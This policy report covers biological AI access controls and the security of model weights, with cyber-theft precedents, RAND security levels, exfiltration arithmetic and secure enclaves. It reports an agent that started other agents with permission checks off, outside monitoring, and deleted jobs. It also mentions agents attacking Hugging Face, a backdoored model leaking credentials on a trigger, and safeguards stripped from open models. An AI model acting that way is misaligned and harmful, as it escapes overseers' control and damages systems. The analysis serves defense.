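Restricting test results does not add safeguards to future design tools. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports in *Risky Business* that most users of powerful biological AI models still encounter no safeguards. It has built a prototype that checks what a user asks a protein design tool to target.

Such filters are harder to build for biology than for text, because a person can usually recognize a dangerous paragraph but nobody can reliably tell what a protein will do from an unfamiliar sequence. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) therefore proposes checking users instead, through a three-tier system modeled on banks' rules against money laundering. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes tighter limits on access to riskier tools. OpenAI has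 already limited GPT-Rosalind, its life sciences model, to trusted partners.

Other proposals cover the data used to train such models. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) compares NTI's framework with a plan, published in *Science*, to restrict biological data. A developer can leave data on dangerous viruses out of a model's training, but anyone who has the model's weights and the missing data can continue the training. Data controls help prevent this, but only for data that isn't already public.

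These proposals are non-binding and could slow useful research. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines how the data plan would have worked early in the pandemic, when scientists needed information about a new virus immediately. Any such system should approve public health laboratories in advance so they don't have to apply during an outbreak. Separate gatekeepers could also burden researchers with different forms and contracts. EBRC (2026), a US engineering biology consortium, wants the federal government to replace the various existing data agreements with a single one.

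User checks can't restrict tools that people have already downloaded, so they would help most with new tools that are better at disguising proteins. Before releasing one, a developer could let the makers of screening software test against it and prepare a fix. Alexanian wants IBBIS to help set up such early warnings. Diggans wants to repeat the original study every six months, because its design tools were already two years old when the paper appeared.

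## Stolen attack tools and the protection of model weights

IBBIS can't recall a file that an approved researcher has leaked, and a developer couldn't recall the weights of an attacker model after a thief copied them. No such theft from a leading developer appears to have become public. The closest precedents are thefts of ordinary hacking tools from the NSA in the 2010s and from the security company FireEye in 2020. Attackers later used the NSA's tools to cause billions of dollars in damage, but the FireEye theft led to no known wave of attacks.

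### The NSA loses EternalBlue

EternalBlue was an NSA program that took over Windows computers through a flaw Microsoft didn't know about. IBTimes UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?* reports that the agency used it for five years. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers then got hold of it and other NSA tools. Security experts told Fortune (2017) that the NSA informed Microsoft of the flaw after learning of the theft. The agency didn't warn the public. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, and on April 14 the Shadow Brokers put the tools online for anyone to use.

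The day after the leak, Fortune (2017) reported that Microsoft had quietly fixed most of the Windows flaws a month earlier. But many users had not installed the update. On May 12 a program called WannaCry began using EternalBlue to spread from computer to computer, locking files and demanding a ransom. Virus Bulletin (2018) reports that it infected more than 230,000 computers in over 150 countries, and that hospitals and utilities were among the main victims. NotPetya, a destructive attack in June, also used EternalBlue. *FireEye Hacked* (Schneier, 2020) quotes a news report that blames North Korea and Russia for attacks with the stolen NSA tools and puts the cost at more than $10 billion.

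### FireEye warns everyone

FireEye tested its customers' networks with tools that imitated real attackers. On December 8, 2020, FireEye (2020) announced that a state-sponsored group had stolen them. The company didn't know whether the thieves would use the tools or publish them, so it released ways to detect the tools at the same time. SiliconANGLE (2020) reported that FireEye's chief executive counted more than 300 of these countermeasures. According to SonicWall's *Breach of FireEye Offensive Tools*, FireEye also listed the known software flaws that the tools exploited, so defenders could check whether they had fixed them.

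CISA, the US government's cyber defense agency, issued its own warning, *Theft of FireEye Red Team Tools* (2020). The agency had received no reports of anyone misusing the tools, and none of them relied on a flaw unknown to defenders. Bishop Fox found that, judging by their names, many of the roughly 60 tools were already public.

FireEye's announcement that it had been hacked sent its shares down by as much as 9.8% (Sebenius, 2020, *Cybersecurity firm FireEye discloses that it was hacked, sending its shares spiraling*). An AI developer raising money would have a similar reason to keep quiet about stolen weights.

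### Why the damage differed

FireEye's openness explains only part of the difference. The NSA had built its tools for its own operations, and EternalBlue worked on a huge number of computers. FireEye mostly rebuilt malware that it had seen criminals and spies use, so many defenders already knew what to look for. The Shadow Brokers also published the NSA's tools online, where any criminal could download them, while FireEye's thieves are not known to have published anything.

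The NSA's silence still did harm. While the agency kept the flaw secret, Microsoft couldn't repair it, a risk that officials are supposed to weigh in the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. After the repair came out, users had about two months to install it before WannaCry, but for the first of those months they didn't know that thieves had a working tool to exploit the flaw. A public warning in March might have persuaded more hospitals to install the repair sooner. Criminals would also have learned from it which flaw to study, so the case for an earlier warning is good but not overwhelming.

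### What a developer could do about a stolen model

FireEye could publish detection rules because each stolen tool was a fixed program that left recognizable traces on a victim's computer. A stolen model stays on the thief's servers, and the victim sees only the commands and code it produces, which can be new every time. The developer could describe patterns in the model's output, but the thief could change those by fine-tuning it. No one could disable the model with an update either. Microsoft's patch stopped EternalBlue from working on each computer where it was installed, but a model can look for other flaws when it can't use one.

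Like FireEye, the developer would still have its own copy. It could run the model on widely used software and report the flaws it found to the people who could repair them. This would cover only some of the flaws the thief might find, because a model doesn't take the same path on every run. The developer could also let many more defenders use the model. Once criminals or foreign spies have it, there is less reason to keep it from a water company that is still waiting for approval.

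To run a stolen model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, a thief would need computers with about a terabyte of memory. That rules out many amateurs, but a criminal group could rent the machines, and the developer couldn't shut them down. By contrast, when access to Mythos Preview leaked in April, Anthropic said it contained the leak within 90 minutes of learning about it, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

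### RAND's five levels

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out the scale from SL1 to SL5 in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). They sorted attackers by skill, money and time, then estimated which could carry out each method of stealing weights. Irregular, the testing contractor whose chief executive co-wrote the study, counts 38 distinct methods in its summary, also titled *Securing AI Model Weights*. The protections in this table are typical examples rather than RAND's full requirements.

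| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical protections |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Good passwords, software updates, protection against common malware |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or attack many targets at once | Encrypted storage, stronger logins, staff who respond to alerts |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Few copies on monitored servers, few people with access, approval by two people |
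| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable state hacking agencies | Encryption of the weights even while the model runs, strict limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | The same agencies' highest-priority operations | Isolated networks, guarded buildings, checks on where every piece of hardware came from |

Even the top level does not guarantee protection. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a 2026 attempt to turn that level into detailed requirements, describes a system that "could plausibly thwart" such operations.

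### Where developers and testers stand

On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below SL3. According to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), this means the companies can withstand conventional attacks but not espionage by technically advanced states. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* reports that the rating comes from two unnamed people and that Reuters couldn't verify it.

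Other evidence supports the report. Anthropic said in August that its protections were designed to stop criminal groups, activist hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that combine several unknown flaws. It said no leading developer could yet stop these. Since SL3 should cover insiders, "slightly below" may describe Anthropic more accurately. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (attacksurfaceai, 2026) also placed the leading companies at about SL3.

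Neither company disputed the rating in the replies ProtoThema describes. Anthropic said that stopping state-backed hackers would take more investment and cooperation with the government, and OpenAI said it used several layers of protection. Tighter security would also slow research by further restricting staff access to data and systems.

No government tester appears to have published a rating of its own. As far as is publicly known, AISI reaches models through developers' servers, so a thief who broke into AISI would find logins and test results but no weights. NNSA ran its tests in a top secret environment, which is probably better protected than a company's research cluster. But the NSA, one of the institutions that SL5 would have to withstand, failed to keep EternalBlue safe despite its skill at breaking into networks and its decades of experience in keeping secrets.

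### Insiders and the two-person rule

Many outside attacks end with the thief using an employee's permissions, so controls on insiders also help against outsiders. Rud.is reports that Anthropic lists ten protections for its model weights. Two people must approve access to the weights, only approved programs can run on the relevant machines, and administrators with special cloud privileges must log in again every hour. Anthropic redacted caveats about six of the ten protections without saying which, so outsiders can't tell how complete the two-person rule is.

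A calculation shows why the rule is attractive. Suppose 50 employees can reach the weights and each independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being willing to steal them (both numbers are invented). If one person can copy the file alone, the chance that at least one of the 50 is willing is about 4.9%. Requiring two people to cooperate lowers the risk about 40 times, because the chance that at least two are willing is only about 0.12%.

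Real insiders are less independent than that. A foreign agency that recruits one employee may also recruit a colleague, and a busy colleague may approve a request without reading it. The rule also fails if one administrator can switch it off. It works best when the second person has a different manager and has to see which file is moving and where.

AI agents complicate this because they act with an employee's permissions. In a case rud.is describes, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. That agent started others with permission checks turned off, and Anthropic's monitoring covered none of them. The company found out only because one of these agents deleted many other jobs. Anthropic thinks the deletion was a mistake and says new controls would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks. An agent copying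 a file would have been much harder to notice. The two approvals should therefore come from two people, with no agent able to approve on their behalf.

### How long it takes to copy a model

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, is a file of one terabyte. The time a thief needs to send it out of a building depends on the connection. At one gigabit per second, which is an ordinary speed for an office:

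1,000,000,000,000 bytes × 8 ÷ 1,000,000,000 bits per second = 8,000 seconds ≈ 2.2 hours

If the site lets out only 10 kilobytes per second:

1,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 10,000 bytes per second = 100,000,000 seconds ≈ 3.2 years

A limit on outgoing data gives defenders time to notice a theft. OpenAI's agents had finished attacking Hugging Face six days before OpenAI began investigating. In six days, a thief with the fast connection could copy the whole file about 65 times. A thief with the slow connection could copy only about 5 gigabytes, or half a percent of the file, and the model doesn't run without the rest.

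A test site can work under such a limit because text takes up little space. If a token is about four bytes, 10 kilobytes per second carries 2,500 tokens per second, enough for 50 agents that each write 50 tokens per second. A company with millions of customers needs far more bandwidth, so the limit gives less protection to a model like Mythos 5, whose weights are identical to those of the public Fable 5. A thief could try to steal the weights from the servers that run Fable 5 instead of from the test site.

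The limit also has to cover every way the weights could leave. A thief who found ten separate connections, each limited to 10 kilobytes per second, would need about four months instead of three years. Compressing the weights to half a byte per parameter would halve that time, though the model would lose some quality. Limiting connections wouldn't stop someone who could copy the weights to a disk and carry it out.

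Attacker models that a tester builds from a public model need extra care. Some fine-tuning methods store the changes in a small separate file, so a thief needs to steal only that file and can download the public model legally. At 10 kilobytes per second, copying out a one-gigabyte file would take about 28 hours.

### Copying a model by using it

A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing any weights. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. In September 2026 the NSA, FBI and CISA said that six Chinese AI companies had done this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

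Limits on outgoing data hardly slow distillation. Anthropic counts an attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and they clearly improve the copying model at high-risk tasks. If each of 10,000 transcripts contained 10,000 tokens at four bytes each, the collection would total 400 megabytes and could leave over the slow connection in about 11 hours. The rival would get a better version of its own model, which is a smaller loss than the original weights. Preventing distillation depends on checking who the users are and noticing when someone collects answers in bulk.

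Training methods are even harder to contain than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that they don't sit in a single file, and that an employee can give some of them away in a short conversation. Someone who learned how OpenAI trained gpt-oss for attack could repeat the training on a public model.

### Why extra sites add risk

A thief needs only one copy of a model and will take it from whichever site makes that easiest. If a developer keeps the model at five sites and four of them limit outgoing data to 10 kilobytes per second, a thief can still copy it in 2.2 hours over a gigabit connection at the fifth. The limits at the other four sites therefore add very little protection.

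The weights also have to be copied to each new site. The transfer limit that slows a thief also slows the owner, so staff must either open a fast connection for a few hours or carry the weights there on a disk. Either method gives a thief an opportunity. The new site also adds its own administrators, suppliers and backups. Anthropic expects weight theft to become harder to prevent, partly because it keeps adding computing capacity at providers whose security varies.

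Developers don't always know where all the copies of their models are. OpenAI needed more than a week to lock away every version of the research model that attacked Hugging Face. According to *Security*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, labs sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own laptops, though the speaker expected this to become rarer. A developer that gave copies to a government agency, a contractor and a few hospitals would have to keep track of those copies as well.

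### Testing without handing over the weights

Structured access usually means remote access, in which outsiders send requests to the developer's servers. They can also go to a sealed site, where the developer runs the model on isolated machines.

A third method uses secure enclaves, which are protected areas inside a processor. The weights arrive at the tester's building encrypted. The chip then produces a signed report of which hardware and software are running. If the report matches what the two sides agreed, the developer releases the decryption key to the enclave, which runs the model. Neither the machine's administrator nor any software outside the enclave can read the weights.

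| Method | Who runs the machines | What stays hidden from the developer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote access | Developer or its cloud provider | Little, unless the developer agrees not to store requests | Someone else may use a tester's login |
| Secure enclave | Tester | Potentially both questions and results | A flaw in the chip could expose the weights, and the developer can't watch for misuse |
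| Sealed site | Developer | Only what the developer agrees not to inspect | The tester must bring a copy of the target and can't attack a live system |

In theory, enclaves seem the best option for classified tests because they protect both the developer's weights and the government's questions. NNSA could have tested Claude in one without its staff being able to copy the model. But the technology is less developed than the idea. In September 2026 the company OPAQUE published the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard that locks weights to approved hardware. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the standard's public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of reports from real chips. The demonstration therefore showed that the rules can work together, but not that they would stop a thief with physical access to the machine.

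For most tests of hospitals and banks, remote access is better because they don't have to guard model weights that foreign spies want. The contract should forbid the developer from keeping records of their weaknesses longer than it needs them to detect misuse. A sealed site makes more sense for a model trained specifically for attack, or for testers who need to examine the model's internals.

### How long custody matters

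Strict custody of an attacker model is worthwhile only while outsiders can't get an equally good one elsewhere. Epoch AI estimates that the best downloadable models are about four months behind the best closed ones overall. For hacking, AISI estimates a gap of four to seven months, based on two Chinese models.

A more recent comparison fits that range. In September 2026, less than six months after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a downloadable model from Z.ai, had weak safeguards and hacking abilities in the same class as Mythos (Ahmed, 2026, *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*). Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued for restricting such models, so an independent test would be stronger evidence. But Anthropic also had a reason not to make the claim, since it makes Anthropic's own restricted model look less special.

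The lag reduces how much protection a site needs. If a site limited outgoing data to about 54 kilobytes per second, over five times the limit in the earlier example, stealing a one-terabyte file would take seven months. By then, the stolen model would be no better at hacking than one that anybody could download. A test site could therefore support more agents without giving up much safety, provided that data can leave only through the limited connection.

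The lag doesn't cover all the time a model needs guarding, though, because it starts when the developer announces or releases the model, and the weights exist before then. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks on November 30 to work on safeguards, and that its chief executive said the delay could last longer. The delay gives defenders more time before the public gets the model, but for at least six more weeks Anthropic also has to protect weights that nobody else can match.

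Thieves could also shorten the lag for everyone by publishing the weights, as the Shadow Brokers published the EternalBlue exploit. Criminals everywhere would then get the model months early, while Glasswing members and software maintainers were still supposed to be making repairs. By the time a model's abilities are no longer unusual, its developer already has a stronger model to protect, so it can relax the rules for the old files but not its overall security.

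This makes the most expensive protection hard to justify for any single model. IFP has published a proposal for a national effort to reach SL5. If that effort took three years (an invented figure), every model that exists today would be obsolete before it ended. The reason to start now is that the models of 2029 may be far more dangerous, and companies can't add guarded buildings and trusted hardware quickly. For the attacker models of 2026, keeping fewer copies and slowing the connections would improve safety more for the same money.

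### Open models that nobody guards

Guarding the weights of a closed model protects much less once an attacker can download a comparable model and strip its safeguards, as FAR.AI did with Llama 3. But defenders can use downloadable models too. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that in July more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, urged policymakers not to ban open weights, arguing that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers. Several of these companies profit when more people run AI. Their argument is still sound for models that criminals already have, because taking those models away from hospitals would not take them away from criminals. It is less convincing as a reason to publish the weights of a model that is well ahead of the rest.

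Any test of a hospital or a power company should therefore include, at minimum, an attacker using an open model stripped of its safeguards. Testers need approval to attack the target, but not to use the model. An organization that fails this test doesn't need access to Mythos to learn that it is in danger. Closed models can then show a smaller number of organizations the attacks that everyone else will probably face several months later.

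An unguarded model can also endanger the tester. Researchers at the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in a downloadable Qwen model using a public dataset and one rented graphics processor, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). When the model ran in a coding tool and encountered its trigger, it leaked the project's credentials. A hospital that ran a tampered attacker model on its own network could let a real intruder in. In a joint paper, Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend checking a cryptographic signature to confirm that the file is the one its developer published. A version whose safeguards a stranger has already removed can't pass that check, so the hospital's testers should download the signed original and remove the safeguards themselves.
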